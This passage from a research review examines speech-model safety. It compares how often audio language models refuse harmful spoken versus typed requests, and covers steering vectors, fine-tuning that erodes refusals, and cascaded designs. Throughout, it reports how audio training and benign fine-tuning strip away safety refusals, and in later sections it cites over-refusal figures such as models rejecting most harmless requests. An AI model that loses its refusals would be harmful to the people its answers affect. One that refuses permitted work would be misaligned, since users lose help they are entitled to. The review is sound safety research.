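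$$\mathbf{v}_{\perp} = \mathbf{v} - UU^{\top}\mathbf{v}.$$

While the model generates its answer, SARSteer adds one tenth of this vector to the hidden states at each layer. No retraining is necessary.

| Model | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | Harmless requests refused before (%) | Harmless requests refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 10.8 | 21.6 | Not given |
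| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 10.0 | Not given | Not given |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8 | 0.0 | Not given | Not given |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Voxtral | 34.0 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The improvement was large only in Qwen2-Audio. It was about ten requests out of 250 in Voxtral and five in Qwen3-Omni. When people reviewed 500 answers, they found that the judge had labeled 43 safe answers as harmful and missed only three harmful ones.

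SARSteer added less than one refusal per hundred harmless requests for Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. Its effect on harmless requests is less clear for the other three models, because Lin and colleagues give only a balanced score for them, the average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the acceptance rate on harmless ones. Qwen2-Audio's score rose from 70.2% to about 80%. At 80%, the refusal rate is 60 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, so the model could have refused anywhere from none to 40% of the harmless requests.

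MiDashengLM's balanced score fell from 57.2% to 53.2%, and the model then refused harmful requests only 6.4 percentage points more often than harmless ones. It no longer gave any harmful answers, but this may be because it was refusing nearly everything.

Typed safety instructions can make models refuse far more harmless requests. One such instruction, AdaShield, which Lin and colleagues adapted from vision models, made Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral refuse 54% to 55% of harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spoken requests that seem harmful but aren't, likewise found that system prompts stressing safety generally increased refusals.

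### Can speech activations steer a model?

Lin and colleagues conclude that speech activations cannot support safety steering, but Foo and Lee raised the margin of harmless requests by 7.24 when they added a direction fitted on speech. The two papers differ in several ways that could explain this discrepancy.

| | Foo and Lee | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio |
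| Harmful requests | Read aloud | Read aloud, with a typed call for detailed steps |
| Harmless requests | Same field, from templates | Reworded versions of the harmful ones |
| Vectors from speech | Harmful minus harmless | Harmless minus harmful; refused minus answered |
| Where they changed the states | Usually one layer at a time | Each layer, during the answer |
| Main outcome | First-token margin | Full answers |

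The order of subtraction may matter most. Arditi and colleagues induced refusals by adding the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones. Lin and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order to get their first vector, so adding it should make a model refuse less, and it did.

Both papers tested Qwen2.5-Omni, which allows a closer check. If $b$ is the balanced score and $r_0$ is the refusal rate on harmless requests, the refusal rate on harmful requests is $2b - 1 + r_0$. By this formula, Qwen2.5-Omni refused 43.6% of the harmful spoken requests without steering and only 1.6% with the harmless-minus-harmful vector. This drop suggests that the vector was a working refusal direction with its sign reversed, so the result is poor evidence that speech has no such direction.

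The refused-minus-answered vector supports Lin and colleagues better. It should point toward refusal, but adding it cut Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal rate to 8.4%. The refused requests may also have differed from the answered ones in topic, in which case the vector would partly reflect topic, but nobody has shown that this caused the drop.

The vector did work in some models. In Voxtral, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 34.0% to 26.8%, more than SARSteer did. In a version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction training, both speech vectors lowered the rate from 62.8% to about 46%.

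Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to how far apart harmful and harmless speech are inside the model. They used centered kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. Harmful and harmless requests scored 0.67 in text but 0.06 in speech. However, there can still be a usable direction between the harmful and harmless averages when the two are widely separated. In Foo and Lee's test, harmful and harmless speech were almost perfectly separable at layer 8, and a speech direction still moved the margin at layer 16.

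The model was processing speech in both halves of the comparison that produced SARSteer's vector, so the method's success does not show that steering vectors have to come from text. Work on images gives more direct support for a direction shared between media. D'Incà and colleagues steered three vision models along directions fitted only on text, and at most layers the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. The steering was not always selective, though, and at one layer of Gemma 3 it led the model to reject 96.4% of the safe inputs.

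Researchers could settle much of the disagreement about speech by reversing the sign of Lin and colleagues' first vector, adding it to Qwen2.5-Omni during spoken requests and counting refusals in the full answers.

### Why a shared direction can still leave a gap

Foo and Lee's results show where refusal depends on the language model, but not why speech would trigger it less often than text. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni, refused every harmful spoken request in their baseline test, so they studied only successful refusals. Explaining the gap would require the margins for the same requests in speech and in text, which no published study appears to report.

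Spoken and typed requests could activate the same refusal direction to different degrees. Suppose two typed requests have margins of 7 and 1, and saying them aloud lowers each margin by 2. The model would still lean toward refusing the first request, now at 5, but would lean toward answering the second, now at −1. Only requests near the boundary would contribute to the refusal gap.

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) finds that models that accept several kinds of input have a refusal direction common to all of them, but that the refusal signal shrinks in the middle layers. Adjusting the strength of that signal raised the refusal rate on harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) attributes the weaker signal to a general shift that non-text input causes in the hidden states. The larger the shift, the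 less clearly the text refusal direction separated harmful from harmless inputs. Counteracting the shift restored much of the lost safety.

Foo and Lee's technique of restoring a request's position along the direction could test whether this happens with speech. Researchers would take requests that a model refuses in text but answers in speech, record each typed version's position at layer 16, and insert it while the model processes the spoken version. If the refusals returned, a weak signal along the shared direction would explain the gap. If they did not, researchers could compare the states at the end of the spoken instruction, as Zhao and colleagues did, to look for signs that the model had recognized the harm.

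## What audio training does to refusals learned in text

A text model's refusals depend on its weights, and developers often change those weights when they teach the model to understand speech. This training can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even typed ones. It can also leave refusals of typed requests intact without extending them to spoken ones. Protecting the text model's weights helps preserve the refusals it already has, but may not teach it to refuse spoken requests.

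### From transcription to spoken instructions

Developers usually begin with a finished text model and first train only the parts that feed it audio. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes this process for Phi-4-Multimodal. In the first stage, Microsoft trained the encoder and connector on about two million hours of transcribed speech while keeping the language model's weights fixed. After this stage, the model could only transcribe speech.

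The second stage taught the model to follow spoken instructions. It used about 100 million examples, counting repeats, of tasks such as translation, question answering and summarization. The encoder was now frozen, and training changed the connector and a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each weight matrix $W$ of the language model as it is and adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices:

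$$W' = W + BA.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Phi-4-Multimodal applies its speech adapter only to input that includes audio, so the model should still process a typed request with its original weights.

Other developers change more of the language model, or none of it. *Lyra* (2024) describes a model whose developers first trained only the connector and later trained the whole language model along with the speech module. In *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026), the developers keep the language model frozen and use its prediction errors only to adjust the speech components.

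Nothing in these stages requires a refusal. Transcription training rewards accurate transcription, even of a harmful sentence. *DeepOmni* (2025) lists the datasets for each stage of one model's training, which include transcribed speech, spoken conversations, math problems and general written instructions. None of the named datasets is a safety dataset, though the paper doesn't describe the contents of one in-house set. The written data served to preserve the model's language skills, but training on math problems may do little to preserve its refusals.

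### What freezing protects

In the formula that splits the loss of refusals, the term $r_B(\text{text}) - r_M(\text{text})$ is the erosion in text. This term should be zero if the language model stays frozen or its adapter switches off for typed requests, but the refusal gap can still be large. The gap can also include erosion that affects only speech, where a model at first refuses spoken requests and then stops refusing them after further training. Only testing the model on speech before and after that training can detect this.

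In Microsoft's own tests with typed requests, Phi-4-Multimodal behaved somewhat differently from the text model Phi-4-Mini, although two models with the same active weights should behave almost identically. Phi-4-Multimodal produced harmful content slightly more often in all eight languages tested, for example 4% against 3.75% in English. It also refused 26.4% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 20.8% for Phi-4-Mini. Chance may account for some of these differences.

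*Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design from IBM. IBM trained the connector and a LoRA adapter only on transcription and translation. To answer a spoken question, the system transcribes it, then passes the transcript to the text model with the adapter switched off. This preserves the text model's refusals.

However, Saon and colleagues' safety test provides little evidence about spoken requests, because the harmful instructions were written. They combined these instructions with noise or unrelated speech, and the model repeated the instructions word for word without acting on them. They take this as evidence that strong refusal behavior survived, but repeating an instruction is not refusing it, and the result mainly shows that a model trained to transcribe tends to do so.

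### How harmless training can remove refusals

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested whether ordinary audio training can make a model stop refusing. They further trained three finished models on harmless spoken questions about subjects such as history and science, as a company might to adapt a model to its users. The training changed only LoRA adapters in the language models and left the audio encoders frozen. They gave each model 520 harmful requests in a synthetic voice before and after this training.

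In the main experiment, Roh and colleagues trained the models on random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of a set of 6,083 questions recorded by speakers with eleven English accents. They also ranked the questions by how close their vectors were to those of harmful requests and trained the models on the closest ones. Even these questions looked innocent, such as one about when the polio vaccine was developed.

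| Model | Harmful answers before (%) | After random 25% / 50% / 75% (%) | Highest rate after training on the closest questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 / 2.9 / 32.7 | 87.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 / 12.3 / 11.0 | 37.7 |

Training on random questions raised the rate in eight of nine cases, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. For Kimi-Audio, training on half of the questions lowered the rate slightly, while training on three quarters raised it to 32.7%. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the recordings that had produced a rate of 87.1%, the rate after training was only 1.0%. Differences between the models may also reflect the training settings, since Kimi-Audio's learning rate was ten times that of Audio Flamingo 3.

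The models still worked after the training. A version of Kimi-Audio that gave harmful answers to 65.6% of requests scored 58.4% on a spoken reasoning test, down from 63.7% before the training.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized harm but had stopped refusing. They attribute this to the language model because the encoders had not changed. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on a quarter of the questions lowered the average position of the hidden states along a refusal direction at layer 26 from about 186 to 34, and the rate of harmful answers rose to 20.2%. Training on three quarters lowered the average position to 8, and the rate rose to 32.1%.

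This evidence that models still recognize harmful requests is incomplete. A frozen encoder ensures that the language model receives the same information, but not that it still identifies the request as harmful. The refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni also came from comparing 519 requests counted as refused with a single one that got a harmful answer, so it may partly reflect peculiarities of that request.

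A typed safety instruction lowered harmful answers to this set of requests to below 1% in all three models. This is better evidence that the models could still tell which requests to refuse, but the instruction may instead have made them refuse nearly everything.

To check whether audio caused the damage, Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on transcripts of the same questions. After training on transcripts of the closest quarter, Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful answers to speech fell to 2.1%, whereas training on the recordings had raised it to 20.2%. But Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on transcripts (16.4%) than on recordings (9.4%). Roh and colleagues attribute this difference between the models to their connectors, arguing that Audio Flamingo 3's connector places speech far from text inside the language model, while Qwen2.5-Omni's design keeps the two closer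 together. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two models.

All the harmful requests in these tests were spoken, so the tests cannot show whether refusals of typed requests eroded too. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* that typed refusals can erode. In one experiment, they trained three Qwen models on 1,400 spoken questions with full written answers. Harmful answers to typed requests rose from 19.5% to 36.3% in Qwen-Audio, from 10.9% to 36.1% in Qwen2-Audio and from 13.1% to 24.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni, even though the training set included harmful questions paired with safe answers.

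### Models that share a backbone

Comparing finished models built on the same text model gives some idea of how much later training matters. Foo and Lee measured how often six models refused harmful spoken requests before any changes to their hidden states.

| Model | Backbone | Spoken harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 68 |
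| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1 | 87 |
| Ultravox | Llama 3.1 | 83 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 | Almost none |
| Voxtral | Ministral | 60 |

These percentages are probably based on about 60 requests, since Audio Flamingo 3's rate of 68% corresponds to 41 refusals. The difference between DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox would then be two requests. The 32-point difference between Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 is much too large to be due to chance.

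LLaMA-Omni is the clearest evidence that a backbone's safety training does not guarantee that the model will refuse harmful spoken requests. Peng and colleagues found a 49-point gap between text and speech, which suggests that the model's main problem is that its refusals of typed requests do not extend to spoken ones.

The high refusal rate for DeSTA2.5, whose language model stayed frozen, fits the idea that freezing helps preserve refusals. But DeSTA2.5 also receives a transcript from a speech recognizer, so its language model can refuse the written words even if the encoded audio alone would not have triggered a refusal. Testing it without the transcript would help separate the two explanations.

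Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 differ in their connectors, their versions of the Whisper encoder and their training, any of which could explain their different refusal rates. For example, one model may have had more spoken refusals in its training data. Foo and Lee don't report refusal rates for typed requests, so their results don't show whether Audio Flamingo 3 lost refusals in text or failed to extend them to speech.

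In Roh and colleagues' test, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to only 7.7% of spoken requests. Most of Foo and Lee's requests came from the same source, AdvBench, so many of the answers that were not refusals were probably still harmless. The low refusal rate therefore does not mean that the model answered a third of the requests harmfully. Roh and colleagues counted every answer that was not harmful as a refusal when they computed their refusal direction, so the direction may mix refusals with misunderstandings and deflections.

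### Adding spoken refusals to the training data

The obvious way to get a model to refuse harmful requests it hears is to train it on spoken harmful requests paired with refusals. Microsoft did this for Phi-4-Multimodal by converting its written safety datasets to synthetic speech. In the company's own tests, harmful content appeared in 3.25% of answers to speech and 4% of answers to text, averaged over violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate.

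These numbers suggest no gap, but Microsoft did not publish results for a version without the spoken safety data, so it is unclear how much that data helped. The outside tests by Savoldi and colleagues and by Aloufi and colleagues were less favorable, which may be partly because they used different requests and judges. Still, converting existing safety data to speech did not make the model as safe with spoken requests as with written ones in every test.

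Microsoft acknowledges that its spoken safety data contained only voices. This may help explain why Phi-4-Multimodal became less safe in RedVox when a typed request came with silence or noise. Another possible reason is that a silent recording switches on the adapter, so the model uses weights changed by audio training to process a typed request that it would have refused with its original weights. Neither explanation accounts for Voxtral's similar reaction.

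Yang and colleagues (2025) answer the question more directly by comparing the same models before and after adding spoken safety data. They used the same test as in their 2024 study, pairing each recording with a typed request for detailed steps. For most of the training, they took 700 harmful questions in 14 categories and had GPT-4 Turbo make each one harmless by changing one to three words. For example, a question about training a dog to kill cats became one about training it to befriend them.

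One method trained only the first token of the answer. For harmful questions the target was "I", the usual start of a refusal, and for harmless ones it was the token with which the original model had begun its answer. Another method, called Reshaping Representation Space (RRS), trained the hidden state that determines the first token. Yang and colleagues first computed a vector $v$ that points toward refusal. If $h_0(x)$ is the original state for a question $x$ and $h_\theta(x)$ the state after training, RRS minimizes

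$$\sum_{x\ \text{harmful}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - (h_0(x) + v)\rVert^2 + \sum_{x\ \text{harmless}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - (h_0(x) - v)\rVert^2 + \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2.$$

The first two sums push harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$. SARSteer does not change the weights and instead adds a vector while the model runs.

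| Model | Training | Harmful answers to speech (%) | Harmful answers to text (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | None | 56.7 | 19.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-Audio | Full answers | 24.9 | 36.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-Audio | First token | 7.6 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-Audio | RRS | 7.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 28.1 | 10.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Full answers | 19.7 | 36.1 | 0.7 |
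| Qwen2-Audio | First token | 2.6 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | RRS | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 10.0 | 13.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Full answers | 34.0 | 24.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | First token | 2.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | RRS | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

First-token training reduced the difference between speech and text from 37.2 points to 3.8 in Qwen-Audio and from 17.2 points to 1.2 in Qwen2-Audio. The whole procedure took about 35 minutes on two graphics processors. The harmful questions in the training data were spoken, but harmful answers to typed requests also fell, so refusals can carry over from speech to text too.

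The encoders stayed frozen and the adapters changed only the language models, so the encoded speech must already have contained enough information to separate most harmful questions from harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the large gaps in the two older models did not come mainly from the encoders losing the meaning of the request.

Training on full answers worked much less well. It lowered the rate of harmful answers to speech in the two older models but raised it from 10.0% to 34.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni, and it made all three models less safe in text. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of suitable safety data for audio models. The models also refused fewer harmless questions afterward, so the data may have taught them to answer more readily in general.

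The other methods may work less well in real use, because both the training and the test used Google's synthetic voices and typed instructions with similar wording. Human speech without a typed instruction would be a harder test.

### Whether safety training in text is enough

No published experiment appears to compare refusals between two copies of the same speech model, one given safety training in text and the other in speech. Indirect evidence suggests that training in text alone is sometimes enough for a model to refuse spoken requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's text refusals transferred well to audio, and Foo and Lee found that speech and text share much of the same refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni. But transfer can also fail badly, as it did in LLaMA-Omni.

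Developers can extend refusals to speech without writing new ones. For part of its training data, Microsoft gave transcripts of recordings to a language model and used the model's written responses as the correct answers to the recordings. If a transcript contained a harmful request and the language model refused it, the speech model would learn to refuse the spoken version. Microsoft used this method to make spoken question answering more robust, and its recordings may have contained few harmful requests. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025) calls its related approach "self-generated cross-modal alignment".

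A convincing experiment would train four copies of a speech model on the same audio tasks. One copy would receive no further safety data, one written safety examples, one the same examples in speech, and one both. Testing each copy on spoken and written harmful requests would show whether spoken examples are necessary and whether written ones keep audio training from weakening the refusals learned in text.

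Savoldi and colleagues found no documented safety evaluation for 24 of 38 speech models, so the public cannot tell how the safety of most existing models was tested. Of the rest, 11 had safety evaluations with a stated language, and three addressed safety without naming the languages. Only three of the 38 had results for a language other than English. An evaluation alone also doesn't show whether the training data contained spoken refusals.

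### The cost of more refusals

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that stronger safety training can make text models refuse harmless requests more often, a problem called over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that a model learns to associate refusal with everything that typically occurs in harmful training examples, including words and phrases that are harmless by themselves. With speech, a model could also learn to associate refusal with a particular voice or recording style.

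The harmless questions in the training data therefore matter as much as the harmful ones. After first-token training with reworded harmless questions, Qwen-Audio refused 7.8% of harmless test questions. When Yang and colleagues used unrelated harmless questions instead, it refused 18.1%. Another method, meant to make refusals more robust beyond the first few tokens, raised that rate to 85.5%. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of spoken requests, but it was nearly useless for harmless questions of this kind.

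*AOR-Bench* tests over-refusal with speech that sounds harmful by itself but is harmless given the background sounds, such as those of an emergency response or a kitchen. The benchmark has 500 basic recordings, and variations in the speaker's gender, emotion and speed bring the total to 3,000. People who checked a sample judged 95.3% of it harmless in context.

All twelve models refused some of these requests. The benchmark also includes the same speech without background sounds as a harmful comparison. It combines the refusal rate $t$ on this harmful speech and the refusal rate $o$ on the harmless recordings into a balance score $m$, the harmonic mean of $t$ and $1-o$. The harmful refusal rate is therefore

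$$t = \frac{m(1-o)}{2(1-o)-m}.$$

The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for six models.

| Model | Harmless recordings refused (%) | Same speech without background refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.2 | 83 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8 | 69 |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8 | 42 |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0 | 90 |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0 | 41 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8 | 83 |

GPT-Audio refused harmless and harmful recordings about equally often, so the background made almost no difference to its refusal rate. Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio told them apart much better. A high over-refusal rate here can reflect poor understanding of background sounds as well as excessive caution. Over-refusal fell in all the models when they also received a written description of the background. Prompting GPT-Audio to reason about the whole scene before answering lowered its rate from 43% to 18%.

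These results make the small refusal gaps in VoxSafeBench harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in both text and speech, but also refuses 5% of harmless requests in text and 25% in speech. Its refusal gap is zero, but partly because it is more cautious about speech in general. Qwen3-Omni, which had almost no gap in VoxSafeBench, might be such a model, since it refused 48.8% of the harmless recordings in *AOR-Bench*.

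However, Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio also had very small gaps, and they refused far fewer of these recordings. Qwen3-Omni's caution also depends on how harmful a request sounds. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, it refused only 1.0% of harmless spoken questions. *AOR-Bench* has no fully typed version of its requests, so it cannot show whether any of the models is more cautious about speech than about text. OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4o compared harmless requests in speech and text and found almost no difference in over-refusal.

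## How cascaded systems compare

In a cascade, the language model needs no audio training that could erode its refusals. If the recognizer's transcript matches the typed request word for word and the system adds the same instructions to both, the same model receives the same input and is equally likely to refuse. The refusal gap is then zero, whatever the refusal rate. *The Alignment Curse*, by Chen and colleagues, therefore treats a cascade as the extreme case in which speech and text do not diverge.

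Products can fail to meet these conditions even with perfect transcription. For example, a voice assistant might add an instruction to keep spoken answers short, which could change how often its language model refuses.

### What a misheard word can do

Transcription errors can create a gap, but only as large as the share of requests they affect. Let $e$ be the share of harmful requests whose transcript differs from the typed version. Among these requests, let $a$ be the refusal rate for the typed versions and $b$ the refusal rate for the transcripts. All other requests contribute nothing, so

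$$\text{gap}(C) = e\,(a - b).$$

Since $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed $e$ in either direction. If the recognizer changes 4% of the requests, the gap is between −4 and 4 percentage points. The gap will usually be much smaller, because many errors, such as a missing comma, have little effect on the language model.

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example from a smart-home test with background voices. The user said "Heat down", the recognizer wrote "Feet down", and the language model produced a command to deactivate the feet. In another recording, a question about rain on Monday became "Is it going straight on Monday?", and the cascade treated it as a question about transport.

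A transcription error could turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The model would then answer instead of refusing, which widens the gap even though the answer is safe. An error could also make a borderline request sound worse and trigger a refusal that the typed version would not, which pushes the gap below zero. The most dangerous transcript would be garbled enough to weaken the refusal but clear enough for the model to answer the harmful request. No published study appears to measure how often that happens.

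### Comparing systems with the same language model

Billa paired the speech recognizer Whisper-large-v3 with the language model that each open end-to-end model was thought to contain, so that differences between language models would not affect the comparison. These were Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no matched cascade because its language model is not public.

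Billa compared the answers one by one, because two systems can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. The measure was Cohen's kappa, calculated from the observed agreement $p_o$ and the agreement $p_c$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}.$$

Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93 when sorting news stories into four topics, which means they gave the same answer about 95% of the time if the topics are equally common. Two cascades that differed only in recognizer size agreed about as closely, with kappas of 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks that can be answered from the words alone. When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so those mistakes came from the language model.

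Agreement was lower on commonsense questions (0.78) and on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative (0.75). On the commonsense questions, Ultravox's kappa was only 0.65 against a mismatched cascade built on Qwen2.5-7B, so that comparison would have made Ultravox's audio processing look more distinctive than it was. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its supposed match, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks.

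Billa hypothesizes that a speech model and a cascade with the same language model should give the same answers on tasks where the words contain all the information needed. Plain harmful requests fit that description, since their words are enough to warrant a refusal. But none of Billa's tasks tested safety, so any conclusion about refusals is an inference. LLaMA-Omni's refusals, discussed below, are a clear exception to the expected match.

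### Reading and erasing the internal transcript

To find out why Ultravox behaves so much like a cascade, Billa used the logit lens to look for a transcript inside it. This method passes the hidden states at the audio positions through the model's output layer, as if the model were about to produce a word there. In the early layers, almost none of the resulting tokens appeared in the true transcript, but 7.6% did at layer 20 and 34% at layer 31. Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23%, with fragments in several languages.

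Billa then gave the text read from Ultravox's layer 31 to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B. On news topics, this copy agreed with Ultravox slightly more closely than the Whisper cascade did (0.94 against 0.93). A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. On sentiment, the kappa was only 0.14, probably because small words such as "not" were lost. Refusals may depend on the same kind of detail, since a harmful and a harmless request can differ by a single word.

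The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the model first produces an internal transcript and then decides whether to refuse. Foo and Lee found that refusals in an earlier version of Ultravox depended strongly on layer 20, where Billa could read very little text with the logit lens. However, the logit lens often misses information in middle layers, because those layers need not store words in the form that the output layer uses.

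Billa also erased text information from the hidden states to test whether the models needed it. The procedure, LEACE, removes the directions from which a linear classifier could predict a chosen property, in this case the first word of the transcript. Erasing these directions at nine layers at once reduced Ultravox's accuracy on news topics from 82.9% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 78.9%. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy also dropped to zero.

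This result is weaker evidence for an internal transcript than it looks. Accuracy fell to zero even on the sentiment task, where random guessing would give about 50%, so the models must have stopped producing usable answers. The erasure was still active while they wrote their answers, and a language model probably needs the same directions to write words as to represent words it has heard. A milder erasure, aimed at the sequence of characters, left Ultravox with 63.8% accuracy on sentiment but only 9.0% on news topics.

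### Background noise

Noise makes transcription errors more common, which raises the limit $e$ on a cascade's refusal gap. End-to-end models also make more errors on noisy speech, and results differ across studies on which design handles noise better.

Billa added a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that can be solved from the words alone. On sentiment and commonsense questions, the end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points. Gemini was two points better than the cascade at judging sentiment in clean speech, but 5.6 points worse with the babble.

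Choi and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the same recognizer and similar babble. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni, an end-to-end model, with a cascade built on Qwen2.5, after training both on written examples of each task. When given smart-home commands in clean speech, the larger versions produced the correct function call about equally often (90.2% for the end-to-end model and 89.7% for the cascade). With babble as loud as the speaker, the end-to-end model was correct 55.3% of the time and the cascade 44.8%.

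The length of the recordings may explain part of the disagreement. A recognizer has almost no context for correcting a misheard word in a command such as "Heat down", but it has plenty in a news story. The quality of the recognizer also matters. *AudioChatLlama* (Fathullah, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared a cascade with an end-to-end model, which was built by attaching an audio encoder to an unchanged Llama-2-chat model. The cascade used the same language model and a recognizer trained on audiobooks. When the recognizer got 4.3% of the words wrong, both systems succeeded on 80% of the questions. When it got 37.5% wrong, the end-to-end model succeeded on 52% and the cascade on 40%, a difference of six questions out of 50.

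None of these experiments counted refusals. A system that understands noisy speech better will also understand more harmful requests, which helps only if it refuses them.

### Which language model is inside Qwen2-Audio

Yang and colleagues took Qwen2-Audio's backbone to be Qwen-7B-Chat, while Billa took it to be Qwen2-7B. The developers' *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names Qwen-7B as the language model, which supports Yang and colleagues on the model family. Billa's own measurements also fit Qwen-7B, since they extend to a layer numbered 31 and *Qwen-Audio* (2023) describes Qwen-7B as having 32 layers.

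Billa's cascade for Qwen2-Audio therefore did not use the same language model as Qwen2-Audio. The low agreement between the two may come from this difference, so it does not establish that Qwen2-Audio processes speech differently from a cascade. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Qwen2-7B was the right model, which would also explain why switching the cascade from the first to the second hardly improved agreement and reduced it on sentiment from 0.62 to 0.54. The results for Ultravox are unaffected.

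The comparison by Yang and colleagues is more reliable but has a smaller problem. Chu and colleagues give the base model as Qwen-7B, without "Chat", and describe their own instruction tuning and preference training. If they started from the version without chat training, Qwen2-Audio learned its refusals from that later training, not from Qwen-7B-Chat. The 3.8 points on text that seem, from Yang and colleagues' figures, to come from audio training would then be a difference between two models trained separately from the same base. This would not affect the 17.2 points that appeared only with speech.

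### Refusal rates in VoiceBench

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a general test of voice assistants, provides direct evidence on refusals. Its safety section has 520 harmful requests from the text benchmark AdvBench, averaging twelve words each and read by one of Google's synthetic voices. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains one of a fixed set of phrases. The table lists the systems tested in both speech and text, with the cascaded systems first.

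| System | Language model | Refused in text (%) | Refused in speech (%) | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Llama | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.5 | 98.1 | −1.5 |
| Whisper + GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 98.3 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.5 | 11.3 | 87.1 |
| VITA | Mixtral-8x7B | 95.2 | 26.7 | 68.5 |
| Mini-Omni | Qwen2-0.5B | 86.3 | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Mini-Omni2 | Qwen2-0.5B | 92.9 | 57.5 | 35.4 |
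| DiVA | Llama-3-8B | 99.2 | 98.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | 96.7 | 96.7 | 0.0 |

Both cascades show only a small gap between speech and text, as expected for systems that transcribe speech before a text model answers. The Llama cascade refused eight more requests in speech than in text. Transcription errors are one possible cause. Another is that, before the requests were recorded, GPT-4o rewrote symbols and other text that can't be read aloud, so the spoken wording may have differed slightly from the typed wording.

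*VoiceBench* was not designed as a matched test, but it contains a matched pair. LLaMA-Omni and the Llama cascade use the same version of Whisper, and LLaMA-Omni's developers started from the same Llama model. The cascade refused 86.7 percentage points more of the spoken requests. The earlier formula splits this difference into what audio training cost in text, the refusal gap, and the effect of transcription:

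$$86.7 = -1.9 + 87.1 + 1.5.$$

After audio training, LLaMA-Omni refused slightly more typed requests than the original Llama model, even though its average score for typed tasks across the benchmark fell from 81.8 to 72.6. Essentially the whole difference between the two designs therefore comes from LLaMA-Omni's failure to extend its refusals to spoken requests.

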